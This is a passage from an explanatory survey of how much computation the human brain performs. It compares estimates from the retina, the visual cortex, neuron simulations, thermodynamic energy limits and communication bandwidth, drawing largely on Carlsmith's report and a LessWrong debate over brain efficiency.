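If a program needs 10^9 FLOP/s to replace a thousandth of the brain, scaling up gives 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. An advantage of this method is that it works without knowing what a dendrite contributes. It does require knowing what the brain region does and whether the machine does all of it, and it assumes that the rest of the brain needs about as much computation, for its size, as that region. Carlsmith doubts these conditions enough to give the results less weight than his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which is based on neurons and synapses.

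### The retina

The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system. About 100 million light-sensitive cells send signals through other layers of cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose long fibers form the optic nerve. Artificial retinas still work poorly, but mainly because engineers struggle to connect a device to those fibers.

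Moravec estimated the retina's computing power from his experience with robot vision. He assumed that it detects edges and motion, and that a computer needs about 100 calculations to do either for one patch of an image. Each ganglion cell gets one patch. Ten updates a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate images, so he multiplied:

10^6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 updates per second = 10^9 calculations per second

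The update rate is debatable because, as Moravec acknowledged, people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Using that rate would raise the figure only fivefold.

A bigger problem is that Moravec's figure covers only edge and motion detection. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, which helps make up for the delay in its response to light. When a regular series of flashes stops, it signals that the expected flash is missing. It suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another, and it adapts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, although its neurons can signal a range of only about a hundredfold. Neuroscientists expect to find more such functions. The whole retina may therefore need more computing power than Moravec estimated.

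Newer estimates come from artificial neural networks that predict when ganglion cells will fire. Carlsmith examines two that were trained on natural images. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used a three-layer network whose predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses of salamander cells. This is fairly close to the best possible score, since the cells' own responses to repeated showings had a correlation of about 0.8. Batty and colleagues (2017) used a different kind of network on primate cells and captured about 80 percent of the variation that a model could explain.

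The salamander network needs about 2×10^10 FLOP to predict one second of a single cell's activity. Most of this computation is in the first layer, which processes the image, and many cells can share that layer. With 5 to 15 cells, as in a typical experiment, the network needs about 2×10^9 FLOP/s per cell. With 2,500 cells, it would need about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith uses the lower figure, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for a retina of a million cells, but says he has no clear way to choose how many cells share the network. The higher figure would make the retina's total 200 times as large. For the primate network, he assumes no sharing, which gives about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

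Scaling an estimate for the retina up to the whole brain requires choosing how to measure their relative size. The brain has about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Even the ratio of their weights is uncertain, because Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams. The table gives the whole-brain estimates for each choice, in calculations per second for Moravec's estimate and FLOP/s for the networks.

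| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Moravec | Salamander network | Primate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4×10^3 | 4×10^12 | 4×10^16 | 4×10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4×10^3 to 10^5 | 4×10^12 to 10^14 | 4×10^16 to 10^18 | 4×10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

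Moravec's retina estimate thus implies between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second for the brain, and the estimates from the two networks imply between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s. Moravec scaled by mass and volume, using a factor of 100,000, and got 10^14 calculations per second. He argued that scaling by neuron count would be misleading because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg preferred to scale by neuron count because the retina's tissue has a different structure and is subject to different constraints.

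The retina may also not be typical of the brain. It probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, has fewer connections, and sends signals mostly in one direction, while circuits in the cortex have many loops. These differences suggest that the brain might need more computation per neuron than the retina. But Moravec suggested that evolution may have refined the retina more than the average neural circuit because vision is so important, in which case scaling up from the retina would give too high an estimate. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to this kind of scaling.

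The much larger disagreement is between Moravec's 1,000 calculations per second for each ganglion cell and the networks' 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. If they are, the functions Moravec left out would have to multiply the computation required by 10,000 or more to explain the gap, which Carlsmith would find somewhat surprising. Part of the explanation may be that the networks are meant to reproduce a cell's spikes, whereas Moravec's estimate covers only the information about edges and motion.

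The networks may also be larger than necessary. Their builders were trying to predict spikes well, and nobody has shown that the task needs networks of that size. The salamander network uses 2×10^10 FLOP/s on black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. With half as much computation, an image classifier can name the main object in ten color images per second, each with 20 times as many pixels. But the retina networks might also be too small, because they learned from a narrow set of images and don't adapt to changes in light. Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence that the brain needs more computation than his main range, which seems about right given how much the estimate depends on the number of cells that share a network.

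### The visual cortex

The image classifier in that comparison is EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses include the correct category about 95 percent of the time, and one person who took a similar test got the same score. The network uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognize about ten images per second, and at that speed the network needs about 10^10 FLOP/s.

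The natural comparison for an image classifier is the visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina. Some evidence suggests that the two work in similar ways. Units in the early layers of image classifiers respond to edges at particular angles, as do neurons in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cortex to process these signals. Other units respond to curves and colors, as do neurons in a later area called V4. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a classifier's internal activity to predict the firing of V1 neurons in monkeys, and it accounted for 51.6 percent of the variation that a model could explain. Experimenters have also used such networks to design images that make V4 neurons fire faster than they naturally do.

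But what an animal sees explains only part of what these neurons do. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons, and the images accounted for more than 15 percent of the variation in firing in only about half of them. In that half, the images accounted for about 28 percent on average. Other experiments found that activity in a mouse's V1 also depends on how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. V1 also fills in missing parts of a moving pattern, and neurons in the visual cortex keep learning, while a simple image classifier does neither. A classifier therefore does an unknown fraction of what the visual cortex does.

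To get an estimate anyway, Carlsmith had to choose two numbers that he describes as very made-up. One is the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes to classifying images while a person is doing so, which he sets at 1 percent in his middle case. The other is the factor by which EfficientNet-B2's computation would have to grow for it to classify images as well as people do, which he sets at 100. He also uses a rough figure of 1 to 10 percent for the visual cortex's share of the brain's neurons. The middle case is then:

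10^10 FLOP/s × 100 = 10^12 FLOP/s for fully human-level classification

1 percent of 1 to 10 percent = 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain

10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 0.01 to 0.1 percent = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain

The factor of 100 has some basis. A larger network called BiT-L took about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 and coped better with unfamiliar photographs. The performance of earlier networks had dropped by 40 to 45 percent on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to be less predictable than the usual ones. People can also recognize far more than 1,000 kinds of things, perhaps 30,000 by one generous estimate, as well as about 5,000 individual faces. But when Geirhos and colleagues (2018) showed images for only a fifth of a second, networks beat people by more than 5 percent on the kind of pictures the networks had trained on.

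Other guesses give results from 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. At the low end, classification takes up 10 percent of the visual cortex and the network's computation has to grow only tenfold. At the high end, classification takes up 1 percent of V1 alone and the computation has to grow a thousandfold, a factor that Carlsmith says he basically pulled out of thin air. The estimate also depends on the task. A network called EfficientDet-D7, which finds and labels several objects in a picture, uses about 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2. If EfficientDet-D7 replaced the classifier and nothing else changed, the middle case would rise to between 3×10^17 and 3×10^18 FLOP/s.

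The share of the visual cortex's work that image classifiers do may have no definite value. Carlsmith compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That question may have no answer, not even "at least a millionth", because a wheelbarrow is useful without doing any definite part of what legs do. If image classifiers are like this, even a very cautious percentage doesn't protect the estimate from error.

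He still treats the exercise as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low. An estimate well above 10^17 FLOP/s requires assuming that the classifier has only about a thousandth of the computing power needed to do 1 percent of V1's work, and he considers that a lot to assume.

Other tasks have produced lower figures. In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler started from a speech recognition system that needed about 10^9 FLOP/s and assumed that the same task uses more than 0.1 percent of the brain, which gives at most 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He got 10^13 from a translation system that needed 10^11 FLOP/s, assuming that translation uses 1 percent of the brain. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil similarly estimated 10^14 from a program that locates sounds. Carlsmith did not check these estimates, and expects them to have the same difficulties as those from vision.

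### Simulations of brain tissue

Some researchers simulate brain tissue neuron by neuron, whereas image classifiers and speech recognizers don't have to resemble the brain. A simulation that reproduced everything the tissue does would be an emulation, and running it would show directly that the computer had enough computing power to do what the tissue does.

In 2007 researchers at IBM and the University of Nevada simulated 8 million neurons, a network that news reports compared to half a mouse brain. The team saw realistic-looking nerve impulses, but the network lacked structures that real mouse brains have. By 2009 Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM had simulated 1.6 billion neurons, which filled all 144 terabytes of their supercomputer's memory. In 2013 a Japanese and German team used 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons, about 2 percent of the number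 in a human brain.

These projects used simple models of the neuron. In 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese collaborators simulated the mouse cortex on Fugaku with far fewer neurons than the 2009 and 2013 networks, but they modeled each neuron as many compartments.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Model of the neuron | Computer time for one simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
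| IBM and Nevada, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | Simple | 10 seconds |
| IBM, later in 2007 | 16 million | 128 billion | Simple | 53 seconds |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 9 trillion | Simple | Several minutes or more |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Simple | 40 minutes |
| Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | About half a minute |

None of these simulations reproduced an animal's behavior. The K computer's network had random connections, because its builders wanted to test how large a network the machine and its software could handle. Chris Eliasmith's group has built smaller simulations of spiking neurons that perform tasks, such as recognizing numbers and predicting how a number sequence continues. But the group designed the circuits for those tasks rather than copying them from a brain, so their success doesn't show that a copy would work.

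The slowdowns are not good evidence that the brain needs enormous computing power. Treating them as evidence gives an estimate thousands of times higher than the top of Carlsmith's range. The K computer could perform about 10^16 FLOP/s and took 2,400 seconds to simulate one second of activity, enough time for 2.4×10^19 FLOP. A human brain has roughly 10 to 100 times as many synapses as the simulated network, so scaling up gives 2.4×10^20 to 2.4×10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain in real time.

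Most of that capacity was probably idle, however. Even with Carlsmith's highest allowances for synapses, neurons and learning, the network would need only about 4×10^15 FLOP for each simulated second, which the K computer could perform in less than half a second. With ten times as many spikes, the arithmetic would still take only two to three seconds. The rest of the 40 minutes probably went mostly to finding synapses in memory and passing spikes between processors. The run is therefore good evidence that memory and communication limit brain simulations, but it is little help in estimating how much arithmetic the brain's work requires.

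DeepSouth, a newer machine intended to address this problem and due to start operating in 2024, is designed to perform 228 trillion synaptic operations per second. That is within Carlsmith's range for the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second in a human brain. But simulating a brain also requires a description of that brain.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much that matters. Researchers have mapped the connections between its 302 neurons. Even if each neuron needed 10^13 FLOP/s, as in Hay and colleagues' detailed model of a cortical cell, all of them together would need 3×10^15 FLOP/s, less than 0.2 percent of El Capitan's measured speed. Several groups have simulated the worm's nervous system and muscles since 2004, but scientists still don't understand how its neurons produce its range of behavior, and a lack of computing power can't be the reason.

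*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews twenty years of work on recording, mapping and modeling brains. According to the main findings listed in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a lack of experimental data limits brain emulation more than hardware or algorithms do. Nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's entire brain at the level of single neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues think that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. Compared with a fruit fly's brain, a mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons and a human brain about a million times as many. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

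### Partial imitation and unnecessary detail

Even a successful emulation would not establish the minimum computing power needed for the brain's abilities, because an emulation uses computing power on every detail the programmer includes, whether or not the task requires it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains this with the example of a pocket calculator in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a calculator's chip as the chip multiplies them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude longer.

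In 2025 Byrnes gave the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 video game console that generally ran at about 3 megahertz, or 3 million clock ticks per second. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly had great trouble getting his emulator to keep up with the original on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was 1,000 times faster. Less faithful emulators had already made the same games playable on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, although they needed patches for particular games and didn't always match the original picture. A program that simulated every transistor of much older machines could not run even *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed on the fastest PC available in 2011.

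One simulation of the transistors in the 6502, the microprocessor in Jonas and Kording's experiment, ran a thousand times slower than the original chip, on a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster. It therefore took about a million times as many clock ticks as the chip itself. Clock speeds are only a rough measure, since a modern processor does more in each tick than an old one, but Carlsmith gives an example that counts operations instead. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2×10^10 transistors and about 10^9 clock ticks per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one FLOP for each transistor at each tick, or 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

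Some evidence suggests that detailed models of neurons have a similar overhead. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed model of a cortical cell, and in their tests the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the model. If an even simpler program could reproduce the cell's contribution to thought, the detailed model's overhead would be even larger.

Byrnes uses such examples to argue for a brain estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s or less, but the examples don't provide a correction factor for the brain. Engineers know what a V100 is for and can count its useful operations, but nobody can do this for a neuron. Synapses and spikes might be like transistors, in which case counting them would give far too high a figure. A simulation of only synapses and spikes might also miss something the brain depends on, as Carlsmith points out, and it would then fail however fast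 it ran.

Imitating the brain's functions avoids the computation needed to simulate biological detail, but may cover only some of what the brain does. EfficientNet-B2's 10^10 FLOP/s is enough for one kind of image classification, but multiplying that figure can't prove how much is enough for planning a journey or learning a trade. The figure doesn't establish a minimum even for classification, because a better network might need less.

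The choice of task can also distort the result. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes a person a lot of mental effort but a computer only one FLOP, so scaling up from multiplication would give far too low a figure for the brain. Recognizing objects is a fairer test, since natural selection would have favored brains that spot food and predators efficiently. For abilities such as writing software, which evolution never selected for directly, a machine's advantage might be closer to the one it has in multiplication.

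## Estimates from energy and communication limits

The brain's energy use and the amount of information its fibers carry both limit how much it can compute. We can measure the first and estimate the second without relying on any model of the neuron. Carlsmith uses the energy supply to look for an upper limit on the brain estimate, an approach he calls the limit method. He also looks briefly at the flow of information as a clue to how much computation is likely to go with it.

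Some physical limits are too loose to be useful. In 2000 Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram laptop could perform at most 5×10^50 operations per second, but at that speed its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. A much tighter limit comes from the heat that computers give off when they discard information.

### Heat from erased bits

The physicist Rolf Landauer described this cost in 1961. Suppose a computer has two memory cells that can each hold 0 or 1, which makes four possible combinations. If it copies the first cell over the second, only 00 and 11 remain, and nothing in the memory shows what the second cell used to hold. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible microscopic arrangements to fall, so the surroundings have to gain what the memory lost, and they gain it as heat. The least heat per erased bit, called the Landauer limit,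 is

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins.

The brain works at about 310 kelvins. It loses its heat through the blood and skull, which are about as warm, so cold air outside the body makes no difference. The limit is then about 3×10^-21 joules per bit. Most estimates of the brain's power are between 10 and 20 watts, and Carlsmith uses the higher one:

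20 joules per second ÷ 3×10^-21 joules per bit = 7×10^21 bits per second

The brain uses perhaps 40 percent of its energy for things other than signaling, such as making proteins, but subtracting that share wouldn't change the estimate's order of magnitude.

Converting a limit on erased bits into a limit on FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Adding or multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get an 8-bit result replaces 16 bits with 8, so it erases at least 8. At that rate, 20 watts would be enough for about 10^21 FLOP/s. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. Hänninen and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the most efficient of the digital multiplier designs they compared erases 8 × n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives the 10^19 figure little weight because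 analog circuits can multiply with far fewer parts. By one estimate, an 8-bit multiplication takes about 3,000 transistors in a digital circuit and 4 to 8 in an analog one.

These ceilings are far above Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, but they are low enough to cast doubt on the highest estimates. The 2×10^21 FLOP/s implied by Beniaguev and colleagues' artificial neuron is twice the ceiling for 8-bit operations. The estimate for simulating the brain's metabolism, 10^25 FLOP/s, is a thousand times even the most generous ceiling. The simulation figure could still be right, because a computer may need many operations to calculate what a molecule does, but it is hard to believe that thinking requires 10^25 useful operations per second. The physicist David Wolpert thought that anyone who believes the brain's work takes much more than 10^22 FLOP/s would at least have to answer this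 objection (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

### Computing without erasing

The ceiling would be strict if the brain performed ordinary FLOP, but nobody knows whether it does. Carlsmith illustrates the problem by adding mortar to his bridge analogy. If every brick needs a pound of mortar and the old brick bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one. But if the old bridge is steel, which may need much less mortar, we can't work out from the amount of mortar how many bricks would do the same job.

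Computation can also be reversible, meaning that it erases no bits. An addition erases nothing if the computer keeps one of the two inputs along with the sum, because it can then recover the other by subtraction. A longer program can save its intermediate results and then run backward to clear them, which takes modest extra time and memory. Factoring the product of two primes may take an enormous number of FLOP, but in theory it requires no erasure, because each product has only one pair of prime factors and so no information is lost. A brain that computed reversibly could therefore exceed the ceiling.

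Carlsmith's argument for the ceiling also requires that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce it. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel seemed to expect something like this. Riedel pointed out that deciding whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right means extracting one answer from trillions of photons and discarding the rest of the information. Ordinary software also erases a great many bits. Paul Christiano was less sure that erasing is the natural way to compute. If evolution had found useful reversible operations, brains might have relied on them from the start.

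Better evidence comes from the energy that the brain's known mechanisms waste. One spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the Landauer limit for one bit. Wolpert stressed that all the machinery behind a spike carries just one bit along the axon, and he expected calculations from Landauer's limit to substantially overestimate the brain's computation. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the limit, and gave the example of cells using billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits.

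A molecule of ATP, which powers most work in cells, releases about 36 times as much energy as the Landauer limit. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2×10^20 ATP molecules per second, so if he is right, matching its useful computation would take at most about 2×10^19 FLOP/s.

Some biological processes are efficient, however. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins, use only about ten times the Landauer limit for each step. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thought some processes in the brain might be close to reversible too. But reversible machines need extremely precise parts, and the brain is warm, noisy and dependent on diffusion. Carlsmith concludes that a requirement above 7×10^21 FLOP/s is very unlikely and that 10^20 is probably more than enough. He admits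 that the most persuasive arguments hardly use Landauer's principle. They rely on the fact that the brain spends far more energy per operation than physics requires, which would be a reason to doubt high estimates even if nobody had calculated the limit.

### How close the brain is to the limit

If the brain wastes most of its energy, future computers might do the same work with far less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell disputed this in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He calculated that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a conventional computer of its size. He concluded that hardware matching the brain would have little room to improve, and that AI would therefore be less likely to far surpass people soon after matching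 them.

Cannell reached this figure by adding further energy requirements to the Landauer limit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV, a unit of energy) at body temperature. He argued that a switch using only 0.02 eV is either wrong half the time or infinitely slow. With 0.1 eV a switch is wrong about 1 percent of the time, and a reliable one needs about 1 eV, some 50 times the Landauer limit.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the LessWrong member DaemonicSigil, responds that a computer needs the higher energy to hold a bit steady against noise, but physics doesn't require it to lose all that energy when it erases the bit. In principle, a circuit could recover most of it and lose only 0.02 eV. Cannell replied that conventional computers do lose all of it and that he meant only those. His 1 eV estimate therefore applies to conventional computers, and a different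 kind of computer could lose less.

Multiplication also takes energy. Cannell treats a synapse as an analog multiplier, which represents a number by how many charged particles cross a membrane. The particles move partly at random, so 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them. This adds up to between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* asked how a process that moves thousands of molecules and ions to send one spike could be anywhere near the limit. Cannell replied that the ions perform a multiplication as well as carry a signal, and that about as many cross at a typical synapse as his calculation predicts.

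DaemonicSigil objected that a machine doesn't have to multiply this way. The analog method takes about 6,000 eV, whereas erasing both 8-bit inputs of a digital multiplication takes only 0.32 eV. That comparison understates the digital minimum because it ignores the intermediate bits, but even the 512 erasures that Hänninen and colleagues counted raise it to only about 10 eV, 600 times lower than Cannell's figure. Cannell complained that the reply left out the wiring inside a digital multiplier, so much of the disagreement is about how much energy the wires use.

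Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometer long, the scale of an electron's wavelength, and assumes each tile uses at least the energy of one bit. The brain's wiring would then use between 0.1 and 1 watt. In his favor, the model gives 10 to 100 femtojoules (1 femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) to move a bit one millimeter, which is about what wires on real chips use. His critics replied that chip wires use this much for engineering reasons. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, and a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

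Steven Byrnes disputed the tile model. He argued that when the voltage at one end of a short chip wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the whole wire rises almost together. No tile has to overwrite its neighbor's bit, so the model's reason for a Landauer energy loss doesn't apply. Another critic tested the model on a 100-meter coaxial cable, a type of test that Ege Erdil had suggested. With a 1-watt input signal, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat. In theory it can carry 160 billion bits per second, so it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower bound. Cannell replied that thicker wires call for longer tiles. The cable shows that the tile model's minimum energy doesn't apply to wires in general, though it doesn't show that anyone could build equally efficient wires a few nanometers wide.

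The contest drew more than 100 comments. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* names four winners, Erdil, DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and the user spxtr, who received $150 each. Cannell helped pay for the prizes. The organizer, a self-described layman, chose the winners for bringing new and substantial technical arguments and did not rule on who was right. He had once given a talk on Cannell's view, but was now much more skeptical of it and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about brain and computer design sensible.

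### Whether machines can do better per joule

Cannell agreed during the debate that he should speak of limits on conventional computation. That qualification makes his claim partly a forecast about engineering, and a much weaker reason to think that machines can't greatly outdo the brain. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he argues that reversible computers would have to be larger and slower to avoid erasing information, and that errors would build up because nothing clears them away. These obstacles are serious, but thermodynamics doesn't rule out overcoming them.

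The two sides' estimates for conventional chips are closer than the argument suggests. Cannell estimated that the graphics chips of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limit. Frank has presented an industry projection in which computers used 100,000 to a million times the Landauer limit per erased bit, and progress would level off at between 1,000 and 100,000 times the limit. That projection leaves room for anything from no improvement to a thousandfold one, depending on which ends of the ranges are right.

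Whether today's machines are more energy-efficient than the brain depends on the estimate of the brain's computing. The Colossus 2 data center is rated at about 2.2×10^21 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers on 946 megawatts, or about 2×10^12 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the brain's 20 watts would support about 5×10^13 FLOP/s. If the brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain is about 20 times as efficient as Colossus 2. At 10^17 it is 2,000 times as efficient, but at 10^13 the data center is more efficient. Programs rarely reach the rated speed, so these figures overstate the data center's efficiency. The theoretical limit for 8-bit operations on 20 watts is about 20 million times what Colossus 2 achieves with the same power.

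Efficiency per operation also doesn't determine how many operations thinking requires. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* objected that a brain could be nearly perfect at doing what brains do even if much of that activity is unnecessary for thought. A machine that skipped the unnecessary activity could then use less energy than a brain, even if its chips used more energy per operation.

A machine might not need to match the brain's efficiency. A commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* argued that even if a computer used 10,000 times as much power as a brain, the electricity would cost less than the local minimum wage. For a 20-watt brain, that would be 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the claim holds only where electricity is cheap or the minimum wage is high. At 1,000 times the brain's power, the cost falls to $2 an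 hour. High energy use would do more to slow the spread of human-level AI than to prevent the first system.

### Comparing how brains and computers move information

The communication method starts with spikes, which carry most of the brain's long-distance messages. Spikes are easier to count than computation because researchers can estimate their number without knowing what the receiving cells do with them. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Katja Grace (2015) proposed comparing brains and computers in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The unit comes from the Graph 500 benchmark, in which a computer searches a large random network by following its links, or edges, from point to point. The search involves little arithmetic, so the score mainly reflects how fast the machine moves information.

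A brain can't take the test. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead treats neurons as the points, synapses as the links, and each spike through a synapse as one traversal:

1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 2×10^13 to 6×10^14 TEPS

Sequoia, the fastest machine on the November 2014 Graph 500 list, reached 2.3×10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of that range. AI Impacts estimated that matching the brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at prices then, and expected the cost to fall below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years.

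Differences between the brain and the benchmark could affect the comparison. A neuron has a few thousand connections, while a point in the test network has about 32. The test network is also random, which probably makes it harder for a computer to handle than a network with many local connections, like the brain. A spike may also carry more information than a traversal because its timing can matter, though one of the researchers expected this to make a difference of less than a factor of two.

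To convert TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight leading supercomputers and found ratios of about 500 to 1,000 FLOP/s per TEPS, with both the median and the mean between 500 and 600. If the brain's ratio is close to the median, its computing power is about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. Christiano gives a reason to expect brains and supercomputers to have similar ratios. A computer with too much arithmetic hardware for its communication capacity leaves some of that hardware idle, while the opposite imbalance lets it move data faster than it can process it. Brains evolved under a similar tradeoff, because computation and communication both use energy and space. A brain that could do 10^20 FLOP/s with its known communication capacity might have done better with less computation and more wiring.

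AI Impacts' TEPS figure is the same product of synapses and firing rates that Carlsmith uses, although AI Impacts describes its estimate as relatively independent of earlier ones. The only new part is the ratio of FLOPS to TEPS, which in effect assigns 500 to 600 FLOP to each spike arriving at a synapse. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the signal and another 1 to 100 for learning. An error in the synapse count or firing rate would affect both estimates equally.

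The ratio is also unlikely to hold for current AI hardware. It comes from a few supercomputers, whose speeds are normally measured in 64-bit arithmetic, and R&D World, a trade publication, warns against comparing such speeds with the low-precision figures that AI companies advertise. El Capitan is 9.2 times as fast in mixed precision as in 64-bit arithmetic, but its network is no faster. If a machine like El Capitan had the old ratio in 64-bit arithmetic, it would have about 5,000 FLOP/s per TEPS in mixed precision, and the same method would put the brain at 10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s. The estimate would rise tenfold without any new evidence about the brain, because engineers had added circuits for low-precision arithmetic.

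Christiano compared the brain with a single Nvidia V100 chip. He assumed that a spike carries about 10 bits, roughly enough to identify in which of a thousand milliseconds something happened. Carlsmith warns that he has not checked the resulting figures for the brain's communication.

| | V100 | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Short-distance communication | 10^12 bytes per second | 10^11 bytes per second |
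| Long-distance communication | 3×10^11 bytes per second | 10^9 bytes per second |
| Memory | 3×10^10 bytes | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, at about one byte per synapse |
| Power | 300 watts | 20 watts |
| Computation | 10^14 FLOP/s | Unknown |

Comparing the brain with a V100 chip gives very different estimates of the brain's computing speed depending on whether the comparison uses communication or memory. The V100 moves information 10 to 300 times as fast as the brain. From this alone, one might guess that it also computes at least as fast, which would put the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith compares this to judging two cooks by their cheesecake crusts when nobody has tasted the fillings. By the table's memory figures, storing as much as the brain does would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s, thousands of times the estimate based on communication.

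### When the arithmetic waits for data

The V100's lead in communication is also less useful than it looks, because an ordinary chip must move each weight from memory to an arithmetic unit before using it. A synapse stores and applies its weight in the same place, so only the spike has to travel.

Suppose a V100 had enough memory for 10^14 synaptic weights of one byte each, and one spike per second arrived at every synapse. Reading the weights at 10^12 bytes per second would take 100 seconds for each second of brain activity. If each spike took one FLOP, the arithmetic would take only one second, and the chip's arithmetic units would be idle 99 percent of the time. If each spike took 100 FLOP, the arithmetic would take 100 seconds, as long as reading the weights. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, therefore matters most if the simple models of the synapse are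 right. Spikes would also require reading weights scattered across memory, which is slower than reading them in order.

Using more chips helps because each reads its own part of the memory. With about 3,000 V100s, each chip holds 3×10^10 bytes and can read them all in 0.03 seconds, so the network could use each weight about 33 times per second. But the chips must then pass spikes to one another, and communication between processors probably took up much of the K computer's 40 minutes.

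A computer can also read from memory less often by using each weight several times after fetching it. Cannell estimated that a single graphics chip from 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. He thought a thousand such chips could hold the network and run a thousand copies at once, with every copy using each weight as it arrived, but could not run one copy a thousand times faster.

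Moving the weights also takes energy. Cannell calculated that carrying 10^15 bits across the three centimeters between a large chip and its memory takes about 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. This estimate doesn't depend on his tile model, since real wires use about that much energy. If the machine fetched a weight only when a spike arrived, 0.1 to 1 times a second, the power would fall to between 300 watts and 3 kilowatts, still 15 to 150 times the brain's total power use.

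## The analogy between birds and airplanes

Writers on AI have long used the history of flight to argue that a thinking machine need not resemble a brain. Birds showed that flight was possible, but the airplanes people eventually built have propellers and fixed wings instead of feathers and flapping wings. Airplanes also burn fuel at a rate no bird could sustain, yet people still use them. Since brains show that thinking is possible, a machine might likewise think without spikes or synapses, and with less computation than a brain performs.

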